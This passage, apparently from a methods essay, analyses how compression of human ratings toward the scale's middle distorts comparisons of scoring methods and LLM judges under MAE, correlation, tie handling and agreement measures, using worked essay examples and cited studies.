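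Suppose k = 0.6 and σ = 1.5, and a method reports the compressed human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its MAE is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. The exact method has a higher MAE of 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.80 = 0.48.

| Method | MAE | Pairs of essays in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.48 | None |
| Compressed like the panel, with random errors | 0.40 | 16% |
| Constant | 0.72 | All tied |

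The noisy method would beat the exact one as long as its errors had a standard deviation below (1 − k)σ, which is 0.6 here. With errors that large, it puts nearly one pair in five in the wrong order. Unlike the constant-answer result, this one doesn't need severe compression. Even with k at 0.77, as for Hollingworth's lines, the noisy method would still win if its errors had a standard deviation below about 0.35 points.

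A program that learns from human ratings also learns their compression toward the middle of the scale. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, notes that essay-scoring programs are usually trained to minimise squared error against human scores, which amounts to estimating the average score that raters would give an essay with those features. If raters avoid 1s and 7s, the program will too. A questionnaire format or formula that was not fitted to the ratings lacks this advantage, so comparing the two by MAE partly measures which one was fitted to the raters' habits.

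### More raters don't help

Collecting more human scores and averaging them reduces the raters' random errors but not their shared pull towards the middle of the scale.

Adding raters can make the wrong answer look more certain. For example, suppose k = 0.4, σ = 1.5, and each rater also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Raters per essay | 1 | 4 | 25 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
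| MAE of the exact method | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| MAE of the constant method | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The constant's error is 13% smaller than the exact method's with one rater and 31% smaller with 25 raters. The extra ratings remove noise that had been hiding the difference, so the comparison wrongly favors the constant by a larger margin.

High agreement between raters doesn't prevent this problem either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 short texts from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the reliability of the nine-person average was 0.996 out of a possible 1. As Tiwari says, chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the programs' disagreement with people. But nine people who all halved their scores' distance from the centre of the scale could agree just as well. Test theory doesn't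 separate the two cases, since it defines an essay's "true score" as the average that a whole population of raters would give it, which includes any compression the population shares. Uto uses this definition, which is standard and suits the purpose of estimating how much random error limits a program's results.

Some researchers compare a program's MAE with the gap between two human markers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), pairs of human markers differed by an average of 6.84 marks on physics essays. A committee of language models differed from the human benchmark by about 13.4 marks under ordinary instructions, but by only 3.16 marks when the prompt included anchors for the marks. The paper attributes this improvement to a pull towards the centre of the human distribution rather than to superior marking. Such a pull does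 not show whether the models can tell strong essays from weak ones.

Comparing 3.16 with 6.84 is also not like for like. If the benchmark were the average of two markers, each marker would be only 3.42 marks from it, because the average lies halfway between them. A result of 3.16 would then be close to the markers' own distance from the benchmark, not less than half of it. A method that always gives the same score can also have a smaller mean absolute difference than the gap between two markers. With normally distributed scores and a two-marker average as the benchmark, this happens whenever random error makes up more than 40% of the variance in a single marker's scores.

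*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, reporting both how far the program's marks are from the average of two graders and how far each grader's marks are from that average. If the graders' errors are independent, even a program that always gave the exact average mark of graders in general would only equal the human figure.

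### What goes into squared error

The effect of compression is easier to see in the mean squared error (MSE), because MSE can be split into separate terms. Below, M is the mean of a set of scores, S is their standard deviation, and r is the Pearson correlation between the method's scores and the human scores.

1. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. So the MSE is (M_s − M_h)² plus the variance of s − h.
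2. The variance of a difference is S_s² + S_h² − 2rS_sS_h.
3. S_s² + S_h² is the same as (S_s − S_h)² + 2S_sS_h.

Putting these together gives:

MSE = (M_s − M_h)² + (S_s − S_h)² + 2S_sS_h(1 − r)

The terms measure the difference in average, the difference in spread, and the lack of correlation between the two sets of scores. In the seven-essay example, the exact method's MSE is 1.71. Its average matches the panel's, so the first term is zero. The difference in spread (2.00 for the exact method, 0.76 for the panel) contributes 1.55, and the correlation term contributes 0.17. About 90% of the exact method's error therefore comes from spreading its scores as widely as the essays' true quality varies. The constant method's MSE is only 0.57, which is the variance of the panel's ratings.

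A difference in average score can distort a comparison too. Tiwari tested two small language models and found that both scored higher than people did, LLaMA-3-8B by 23 points out of 100 and Qwen2.5-7B by 10. On the 60 texts that tested whether a program follows instructions, Qwen had the smaller MAE (16.4 against 24.6), but LLaMA's scores correlated better with the human ones (0.46 against 0.15). LLaMA's larger upward bias probably accounts for much of its larger MAE.

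The formula also gives the spread that makes a method's error as small as possible. For a fixed correlation, the part of the MSE that depends on S_s is S_s² − 2rS_hS_s, which is smallest when

S_s = r × S_h

In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) derived this for computer models of river flow. Since r is below 1 in practice, tuning a model to minimise squared error tends to produce flows that vary too little. In one Austrian river basin, the flows from a model tuned this way had a correlation of 0.86 with the observed flows and 90% of their spread. The model's flow rose by an average of only 0.77 for each extra cubic metre per second in the river, so on average it underestimated flood peaks.

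For ratings, the two kinds of compression multiply. If the panel keeps 60% of the true spread and a method correlates at 0.7 with the panel, the method's mean squared error (MSE) is smallest when its scores keep only 42% of the true spread (0.6 × 0.7). The same spread minimises the MAE when the gaps are normally distributed around zero, because the MAE is then about 0.80 times the square root of the MSE. Hallmen and André's program roughly fits this rule. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 against the experts' 0.99, a ratio of 0.44, and its rank correlation with them was 0.53.

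A program can thus reduce its error by learning how cautious the raters are, without getting better at telling good items from bad ones. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) prove the same decomposition in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*. They studied a common pattern in training, in which a program's correlation with the target stops improving early while its squared error continues to fall. They point out that adjusting the average and spread of its scores is enough to produce this pattern. Their remedy includes changing the training objective to strengthen the part based on correlation.

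River researchers have long used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a version of squared error that includes the constant method as a baseline. It is 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the observations, so a perfect match scores 1 and a model that does no better than always predicting the observed average scores 0. Reporting something like this for ratings would have been useful in several of the studies above, but it exposes only useless methods. The exact method's efficiency on the seven essays is −2, so it would appear much worse than always predicting the average.

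### Matching the measure to what a method reports

Even with a perfect reference, a comparison can go wrong if the error measure doesn't suit the kind of answer that the methods give. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed this with simulated daily prices of a volatile asset. On most days the value was small, but now and then it was very large. Three imaginary forecasters predicted it for 100,000 days:

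| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | The true average for that day | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The statistician knows everything anyone could know about the next day, but still has a higher absolute error than the pessimist. This is because the statistician reports the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. The quantity being forecast is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean, so the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 is often closer to the outcome. When Gneiting added a forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported the median, that forecaster had the lowest absolute error of all, 0.86.

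Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for forecasts must either announce the error measure beforehand or say which quantity to report, such as the mean, and then use a measure that is smallest for that quantity. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to judge reported means by absolute error, since a forecaster who had known the measure would have reported something else. The mistake may also affect real comparisons. In *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a chapter on predicting infectious disease, a naive method beat the model-based forecasts on absolute error, and the chapter refers to Gneiting's point that the model's forecast is optimal only for squared error.

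Rating forms follow neither of Gneiting's rules. They don't specify whether a score should be the mean, median or mode of what the rater believes, and nobody tells the rater how a researcher will later measure error. Suppose three readers are all 40% sure that an essay deserves a 7, with the same doubts as in the earlier example, and one reports the median, one the mean and one the mode. They would rank in that order on absolute error, but the mean would rank first on squared error.

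Human reference scores can also summarize a belief differently from the method being tested. Suppose everyone on a panel holds that reader's belief and reports its mean, 5.68, on a slider, while a program holds the same belief and reports its mode, 7. Their scores differ by 1.32 points even though they agree about the essay. A researcher could easily conclude from this gap that the program misjudged the essay.

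Gneiting's rules can't fully solve this problem because they assume that the true value is eventually observed, as tomorrow's price will be. With ratings, the "outcome" is another set of reports, and the researcher doesn't know which summary the raters used.

### Compressed raters against an exact standard

The same mismatch can penalise human raters when they compress their scores and the standard doesn't. Suppose an exam board knows the latent positions of the seven essays and uses MAE to compare its markers' scores with them. The panel that never put an essay above a better one has an MAE of 1.14. Another marker gives 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and 7, wrongly putting A above B, C above D and E above F. The board would prefer this marker, whose MAE is 6/7, or 0.86.

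The panel's scores really are further from the true scores, but this does not show that the panel knows less about the essays. The panel loses some information when it gives essays the same score, but much of its error comes from consistently pulling scores towards 4.

Compression doesn't always count against people here. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, a single observer who reported 0.8 times a noisy reading was more accurate than one who reported the reading itself, but a panel of such observers ended up too close to the centre. The MAE for panels of different sizes shows where the gain turns into a loss:

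| Observers in the panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE if all report their raw readings | 3.19 | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.01 |
| MAE if all report the mean of their belief | 2.85 | 2.21 | 1.95 | 1.51 |

With three or more observers, a panel whose members compress their ratings is further from the truth than one whose members don't, even though each member's compressed rating is the best possible individual report. An exam board would therefore reach a different verdict if it judged markers individually rather than as panels.

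### When absolute error is fair

The case against ranking methods by their MAE from human scores depends on four premises:

1. The purpose is to find out where the items really stand, and not what people will say about them.
2. The human scores are compressed.
3. The methods differ in how much they compress their own scores.
4. Users need the order of the items or their relative distances, and don't act on the numbers as they are.

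If all four conditions hold, a method with a larger MAE may well be the better one. If any of them fails, there is a stronger case for ranking methods by MAE.

The premise about purpose fails when researchers want to predict people's answers rather than measure latent quality. A company that wants to know how customers will fill in its survey, for example, doesn't need the latent quality of its seats and meals. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) tests predictions of how each of 30 people would rate images. It uses MAE because rank correlation can't show how large the errors are, which matters when people differ in their average score and in their use of the scale. It also compares the program's error with how much people's own ratings of an image vary, which requires a measure in scale points. If a person never goes above 5, a program that predicts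 7 is wrong, even if the picture is beautiful. The exact method would be a poor choice here, and its high MAE would correctly reflect that. The constant-answer baseline is still worth reporting, because a program can do well on people who give everything much the same score without having learned anything about their taste.

Compression in the human scores is no longer a problem when the reference is an objective measurement, such as the typists' counts of correct answers or Hollingworth's ruler measurements. A large MAE then means that the scores are far from the truth, whatever the reason. But absolute error and squared error still favour methods that shrink their scores by about r. This is reasonable if someone acts on each score separately, since shrinking a noisy score brings it closer to the truth on average, but less so when the goal is to find the few extreme items, as with floods.

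If the methods all compress scores to the same degree, their errors differ only because of their random errors and their averages, and the MAE ranks equally lenient methods correctly. Two panels of similar readers who use the same form may compress about equally. Compression probably differs more between a seven-point form and a slider, or between people and a program that reports its most probable value.

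The premise about order fails when a decision depends on the score itself, as with a pass mark. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes relative decisions, such as which of two essays is better, from decisions against a fixed standard. It cites a study of writing assessment in which human and program raters agreed on the order of essays but not on the scale. A program that scores every essay a point too low ranks students correctly but still fails some who should pass. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses MAE because it expresses disagreement in the same units as the grades. It also plots the difference between two markers' scores against the average of the two, which shows whether agreement gets worse at the extremes. For the exact method and the panel, the differences would rise steadily from −2 for essay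 A to +2 for essay G, a pattern that the MAE alone does not show.

Even with a pass mark, MAE is only a rough guide to how well a method's decisions match the panel's. Suppose a course admits every essay that the panel scores 5 or more, which means F and G. The exact method would also admit E, which is one wrong decision. The constant method would admit no essays, which is two wrong decisions, yet its MAE is half as large. When a cut-off determines the decision, counting wrong decisions is more direct than averaging gaps over essays far from the cut-off.

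## Comparing methods by rank or correlation

Someone who needs only the order of the essays, not their scores, can compare methods with a correlation coefficient instead of an average gap. The three common coefficients run from −1, when high scores in one set go with low scores in the other, to 1, when the two sets match. Under all three, a method that gives every essay the same score can't beat a perfect one. But the coefficients have their own faults, and compressed ratings make several of them worse.

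### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each item, multiply the distance of the method's score from the method's average by the distance of the human score from the human average. Then average the products and divide by both standard deviations:

r = average of (s − M_s)(h − M_h), divided by S_s × S_h

For the exact method and the panel, the products average 1.43 and the standard deviations are 2.00 and 0.76, so r is 0.945.

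Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive factor doesn't change r, because the formula for r subtracts the averages and divides by the standard deviations. The compression formula, h = m + k(t − m), does only these two things. A panel that shrank every distance from m by the same factor k, and could give fractional ratings, would therefore correlate perfectly with the latent positions.

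Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. Items with the same score share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the panel's ratings become 1.5, 1.5, 4, 4, 4, 6.5 and 6.5. Rho equals r here, at 0.945, only because the panel's three scores and their ranks are both evenly spaced.

Kendall's tau compares items two at a time. A pair is concordant if the method and the panel put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. The basic version, which *Metric Match* (2026) defines, is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant ones, divided by the number of all pairs. If there are no ties, this is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs minus 1, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) points out. The more common tau-b adjusts for ties:

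tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_s))

C and D count the concordant and discordant pairs, T_h counts pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_s counts pairs tied only in the method's scores. The seven essays make 21 pairs. The exact method and the panel order 16 of them the same way, and the panel ties the other five, so tau-b is 16/√(21 × 16), or 0.873.

Rho and tau depend only on order, so any change that preserves the order leaves them the same. A pull toward the middle that is stronger near the ends of the scale can change r somewhat, but it doesn't affect rho or tau as long as the order is preserved. Rho and tau also don't require the steps between options to be equal.

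All three measures are undefined for the constant method, because its scores don't vary and the formulas would divide by zero. With k = 0.6, the noisy method that shares the panel's compression had a smaller MAE than the exact method, but its r is only 0.87, while the exact method's is 1. The noisy method's tau is 0.68, because it puts 16% of pairs in the wrong order. Correlation therefore ranks these two methods in the opposite order from MAE.

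### Ties

The exact method scores 0.945 rather than 1 because the panel rates in whole numbers, so some essays that differ in quality get the same rating. A method that copied the panel's ratings, ties included, would score 1 on all three measures. Smooth compression alone therefore doesn't lower the exact method's score, but compression followed by rounding does, because raters who use only three points of a seven-point scale are in effect using a three-point scale.

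Ties are very common in human ratings. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) found an average proportion of ties of 0.557 in the ratings it examined. The way a measure handles ties can determine the result. For the exact method and the panel, tau is 0.76 when the denominator includes all pairs, 0.87 in the tau-b version, and 1 when tied pairs are left out.

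*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with six items that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One method scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake is reversing the last two. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives different scores to four items that people scored the same. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first method and 0.77 for the second.

The effects were also large in real data from a yearly contest for programs that score translations. The contest's organisers had used four different versions of tau since 2010. On English-to-German translations, the program GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first of 18 on tau-b but 15th on an older version that counts a method's ties as mistakes.

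Undefined values can also distort a comparison. The organisers calculated tau separately for each source sentence and averaged the results, leaving out any sentence where a program gave all the translations the same score, because tau is then undefined. MaTESe had a higher average than Metric-X (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X did better, with 0.296. Rounding a program's scores coarsely could therefore raise its average, since the hard sentences would be left out. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by counting an undefined rho as 0, but Deutsch and colleagues object that this is unfair to a method that gives equal scores to items people also scored equally.

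Deutsch and colleagues prefer to report the share of pairs that a method orders correctly or ties when people do. Because some programs almost never give two items the same score, the researchers also count small differences as ties, choosing for each program the cut-off that gives it the best result. GEMBA-GPT-4 came sixth by this measure.

This is fair if the human ties are real. In their data they probably were, because expert translators had counted errors and most tied pairs were two translations with no errors. The panel's tie between essays A and B is not real, but the measure (without the cut-off) still gives the exact method 0.76 and a copy of the panel's ratings 1, so it rewards compression. It also makes the constant method competitive again. On the English-to-German data, where more than half the pairs were tied, a constant score got 0.534 and the best program only 0.605.

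Tau-b has the opposite problem when someone uses the scores to pick the best item. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had language models score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats, and compared the scores with earlier ones by GPT-4, not with human ratings. With one of the models, tau-b was higher for a simple accept/reject verdict (0.548) than for a 0–100 scale (0.515), but tau-a, which divides by all pairs, was lower (0.222 versus 0.384). The verdicts left the top answer tied for 78% of prompts, so choosing one would usually have meant picking at random. However, when Gondara and colleagues trained new models on the selected answers, they could not detect any difference between the formats.

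Ties don't always matter much. For each household-scoring tool it tested, *Street-Level AI* (2025) broke ties at random ten times, and rho between any two of the resulting rankings stayed above 0.98. Random tie-breaking does less harm when many items are spread over many scores, but a compressed scale uses few scores.

### Which items the study includes

A method's correlation (r) with people's ratings also depends on how much the items differ. If a researcher tests only similar items, r falls because the real differences shrink while the method's errors stay the same size. *Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024) shows this using 1,000 simulated points with an r of 0.80, and using programs that rate the quality of speech recordings. For normally distributed scores with an r of 0.80, the standard formula for range restriction gives an r of about 0.58 within the top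 third of the items and 0.31 within the middle third.

Compressed whole-number ratings can leave the correlation undefined. If the researcher tested only essays C, D and E, the panel would have given each a 4, and all three measures would be undefined, even for the exact method.

The mix of items can also make a method look too good. A program's scores may correlate well with people's ratings over a large collection because some questions get better answers than others, even if the program is poor at choosing among answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) separates the correlation that comes from differences between questions from the correlation that comes from differences among answers to the same question. In essay scoring, a program could similarly correlate well with people by learning which topics students write well about.

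A few extreme items have a similar effect on Pearson's r. Suppose a panel scores four essays 4, 4, 5 and 5, and a method scores them 4, 5, 4 and 5. Then r, rho and tau-b are all 0. If the researcher adds a blank page that the panel and the method both score 1, r rises to 0.91, rho to 0.56 and tau-b to 0.50, although the method is no better at judging the real essays. Compressed ratings are vulnerable to this because most of them lie close together. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) therefore uses tau-b instead of r, as most of its human scores lie between 90 and 100.

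*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) shows how much outliers can affect a correlation. Across 22 English-to-German translation systems, scores from the automatic metric YiSi-2 correlated with human scores at r = 0.92, but without two outlier systems r was −0.01. Removing outliers can also hide a metric's real mistakes. On English-to-Russian translations, YiSi-2 had an r of −0.77 because it gave a very bad system a high score, and removing that system raised r to 0.13. It is therefore safer to report r both with and without outliers.

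Small samples make the coefficients more uncertain. In Ragano and colleagues' simulation, the coefficients stabilized at around 100 items, but many of the speech and image collections they list have only 25 to 60 test conditions. They propose counting only pairs of items whose average human ratings have non-overlapping confidence intervals, and reporting the share of those pairs that the method orders correctly. This share varied less with the choice of items and raters than r, rho or tau did. Compressed ratings would leave fewer pairs to count, because the averages would be closer together but the raters' random errors wouldn't necessarily be smaller.

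Choosing items carefully can also make a comparison more informative. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to come across. Nine language models predicted the answers about equally well when the pairs were random, because the models mostly picked the same sentence. Clear differences appeared on pairs chosen because two models disagreed. The results for such pairs don't show how often a model is right on ordinary ones.

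### The ceiling that noisy ratings impose

Human scores contain random error that no method can predict. Even a method that output the true averages would correlate at less than 1 with the observed ones, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out. Reliability is the share of variance in the human scores that isn't random error, and its square root is the highest expected correlation for any method. If the reliability is 0.64, for example, the highest expected r is 0.80.

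If a method's errors are unrelated to the raters' random errors, its r is its correlation with the error-free scores multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Noise therefore lowers r by the same proportion for every method tested on the same ratings, and doesn't systematically change their order. But an r of 0.6 on one set of ratings may be a better result than 0.7 on a more reliable set.

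Compression lowers the ceiling on r if the raters' random errors stay the same size. Suppose the latent positions have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each rater makes errors with a standard deviation of 1. The exact method would then have an r of 0.83 with a single rater who didn't compress, but only 0.51 with one whose k was 0.4. Averaging the ratings of 25 such raters would raise it to 0.95. More raters therefore help here, whereas with the MAE they only made the constant method's misleading lead look more certain.

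Agreement between two human raters is a poor guide to the highest agreement a program can reach. Uto simulated 1,000 essays scored from 0 to 10 by two raters with an error standard deviation of 2. A program that knew every true score had an r of 0.90 with the average of the two raters. Its weighted kappa, an agreement measure explained below, was 0.89, compared with 0.68 between the raters. As with the physics markers, the average of two raters is easier to match than either rater alone, so a program can agree with the average more than the raters agree with each other without being a better judge than either.

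Reliability reflects only random error, so a high noise ceiling doesn't show that the human scores are the right target. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one program with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The program's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Both groups' averages were reliable, so a correction for noise would not have flagged a problem with either group. It also wouldn't flag a panel whose members all compress their ratings.

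### When people disagree with each other

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warned in *Beyond Correlation* that a single coefficient for a whole data set can make a program that rates poorly look as good as a human rater. Their main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. They calculated it for all items, and separately for items on which people agreed and items on which they disagreed.

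Two of the tests used language models. Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Mistral Large 2 rated the relevance of summaries from 1 to 5.

| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Program with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, all | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs, people unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sentence pairs, most disagreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
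| Summaries, all | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Summaries, people unanimous | 14% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Summaries, most disagreement | 19% | −0.09 | 0.32 |

The programs seemed to match people overall, but they fell well short on the items that people found clear. Elangovan and colleagues got the same pattern from a simulated rater that chose labels at random. If two people disagree about an item, a third label can't agree with them less than they agreed with each other, so a data set with many such items makes any rater look better.

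"Beyond Correlation: The Impact of Human Uncertainty in Measuring the Effectiveness of Automatic Evaluation ..." recommends reporting results separately by level of human agreement. For matters of taste, it also proposes comparing whole distributions of ratings instead of single scores. The method groups items by their median human rating, then compares how often people and the program gave each score within each group. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The paper acknowledges that this can miss a large error on a single item.

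Their third proposal was to plot these distributions, and one plot shows compression that the coefficients did not. Mistral Large 2's ratings of the summaries' coherence had an alpha of 0.49 with human ratings, not far below the 0.55 among the human raters. But the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

Ties affected their results too. On the summaries with unanimous relevance ratings, Claude 3 Sonnet's rho rose from 0.49 to 0.60 when they used averages instead of medians. The human scores were the same either way, so the gain came from the model's scores, presumably because averaging repeated runs separated summaries that the medians had tied.

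Later work supports the warning about overall figures but shows that figures for separate groups also need care. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings of computer code and of the notes programmers write about their changes. On the notes whose explanations people disagreed about most, GPT-4's alpha with the median human rating was 0.63, while people's alpha with each other was 0.40. However, GPT-4 had an advantage because the median is less noisy than one person's ratings. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the others, people's alpha was 0.57, and the remaining gap could easily have been due to chance.

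Selecting items on which raters disagree gives the program compared with them another false advantage, because it guarantees that those raters agree poorly with each other. He et al. tested this on code summaries by putting a human rater in the program's place. On items where the other two raters disagreed, this person seemed to beat them by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

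The same logic applies to the unanimous items in Elangovan and colleagues' results. Selecting items for unanimity guarantees an alpha of 1.00, which a new human rater would probably not reach, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.43 overstates how far the program was behind people. Judging from He and colleagues' data, it was still behind. The best program from each original study scored below the matched human baseline on all nine overall comparisons, and three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

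He and colleagues also propose a single score, where 0 means random scoring and 1 means matching the level of agreement among people. Items that people agree about get more weight. Because the score is based on distances between ratings, it would presumably penalize a method that spreads its ratings more widely than a panel whose ratings are compressed toward the middle.

### Measures of agreement

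A constant shift in scores can change the MAE but not correlation measures. If a method scored every essay two points higher than the panel, r, rho and tau-b would all be 1, although the shift would matter wherever there is a pass mark. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* therefore treats strong correlation as necessary but not sufficient for agreement. Tiwari's two small language models both scored texts too high, which their overall correlations with people (0.28 and 0.34) do not show.

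Several measures try to capture both order and agreement. The concordance correlation coefficient is r multiplied by a factor that is 1 only if the two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread:

concordance = r × 2S_sS_h / (S_s² + S_h² + (M_s − M_h)²)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. Its consistency version ignores differences between the raters' averages, so for two sets of scores it equals the concordance correlation without the term for the difference in averages. Its absolute-agreement version includes those differences, and for two sets of scores it differs from the concordance correlation only by a small correction for the number of items.

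Kappa measures how much better than chance two raters agree. Plain kappa counts only identical answers as agreement, and the correction for chance can be large. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), one program's answers matched people's 85% of the time on a set of chatbot comparisons, but kappa was only 0.51. For rating scales, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which treats a two-point disagreement as four times as bad as a one-point disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the squared error expected by chance. On an equally spaced scale, this is essentially the concordance correlation, and Uto uses one to approximate the other.

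The table compares four methods with the panel's ratings of the seven essays. The compressed method with mistakes rates them 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so it ties A with C and wrongly puts B above C.

| | Exact | Compressed, with mistakes | Panel's scores plus 2 | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (lower is better) | 1.14 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| Pearson's r | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1 | undefined |
| Spearman's rho | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1 | undefined |
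| Kendall's tau-b | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1 | undefined |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Concordance, or quadratic weighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0 |

The agreement measures give the constant method 0, so they avoid the MAE's worst failure. But both versions of the intraclass correlation, the concordance correlation and weighted kappa all penalise a difference in spread, so they rank the method that makes mistakes above the exact one. This penalty would be appropriate if a program bunched its scores and people didn't. Here the panel bunches its scores, so the penalty falls on the exact method. If the method and the panel compress their scores equally, none of these measures detects it.

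Concordance penalizes the exact method less than MAE does. If the human scores are compressed by k and contain no other error, the exact method's concordance is 2k/(1 + k²), which is 0.97 for k = 0.77 and 0.88 for k = 0.6. At k = 0.6, the exact method has slightly higher concordance than the noisy method that shares the panel's compression (0.88 against 0.87), but it does worse on MAE. At k = 0.5, it does worse on both.

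This matters for essay marking, where weighted kappa is the standard measure. Uto's ceiling for kappa assumes that the program's scores have the same average and spread as the human scores. If the raters had compressed their scores, a program whose scores varied as widely as the essays' actual quality could not reach that ceiling.

Researchers can measure both correlation and agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first tested whether the ratings of 54 language models correlated with human ratings at an r of at least 0.80, and 36 did. Of those, 27 also had a kappa with people that was close to the kappa between people. A model that failed only the second test may still have ordered the items well.

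### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method put items in the right order? | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau-b | Report how many ties there are, and in which scores |
| Can it pick out the best item? | Tau-a, or how often its top choice is right | Calculate it within each group of items that compete |
| Do its scores rise in step with human scores? | Pearson's r | Plot the scores, and check the result without outliers |
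| Can its scores replace human scores on the same form? | Concordance, absolute-agreement intraclass correlation, quadratic weighted kappa or MAE | A method that compresses less than the raters will look worse |
| Does it agree with people apart from being harsher or more lenient? | Consistency intraclass correlation | It still penalises a difference in spread |
| Is it as good as another human rater? | The method's agreement with the panel, compared with each rater's agreement with the rest | Don't choose the items by how much those raters agree |
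| Does it show how far apart items really are? | Any error measure, against known positions | Human ratings alone can't answer this if they may be compressed |

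## Correcting the scores before comparing them

Rank and correlation measures avoid the effect of compression by ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. Researchers can also estimate the compression, remove it, and compare the corrected scores by absolute error. The corrections range from a simple adjustment of average and spread to statistical models with thousands of parameters. None of them can show how strongly a whole panel compresses its scores without information beyond the ratings.

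### Matching the average and the spread

The simplest correction gives a method's scores the same average (M) and standard deviation (S) as the human scores:

corrected s = M_h + (s − M_s) × S_h / S_s

*TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used this formula in a test of programs that edit photographs. Five people rated each edit in a subset of the edits from 1 to 5 on three criteria, such as whether it followed the instructions. A language model rated every edit, but its scores had a different distribution from the human ones. The paper calculated the averages and standard deviations on the subset that people had rated, and applied the correction to all the language model's scores.

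For the seven essays, the panel's standard deviation is 0.76 and the exact method's is 2.00, so the correction multiplies the distance of each exact-method score from 4 by 0.38.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | |
| Exact method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1.14 |
| Exact method, corrected | 2.87 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 4 | 4.38 | 4.76 | 5.13 | 0.22 |

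The exact method now beats the compressed method with mistakes. The latter keeps its MAE of 0.29 because its scores already have the same spread as the panel's. The constant method drops out of the comparison, as it did with the correlation coefficients.

Matching removes two of the three terms in the squared error, the differences in average and spread, and leaves 2S_h²(1 − r). Ranking methods by their corrected squared error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Pearson's r. The result is conveniently in scale points, but it is as sensitive as r to outliers and to the mix of items.

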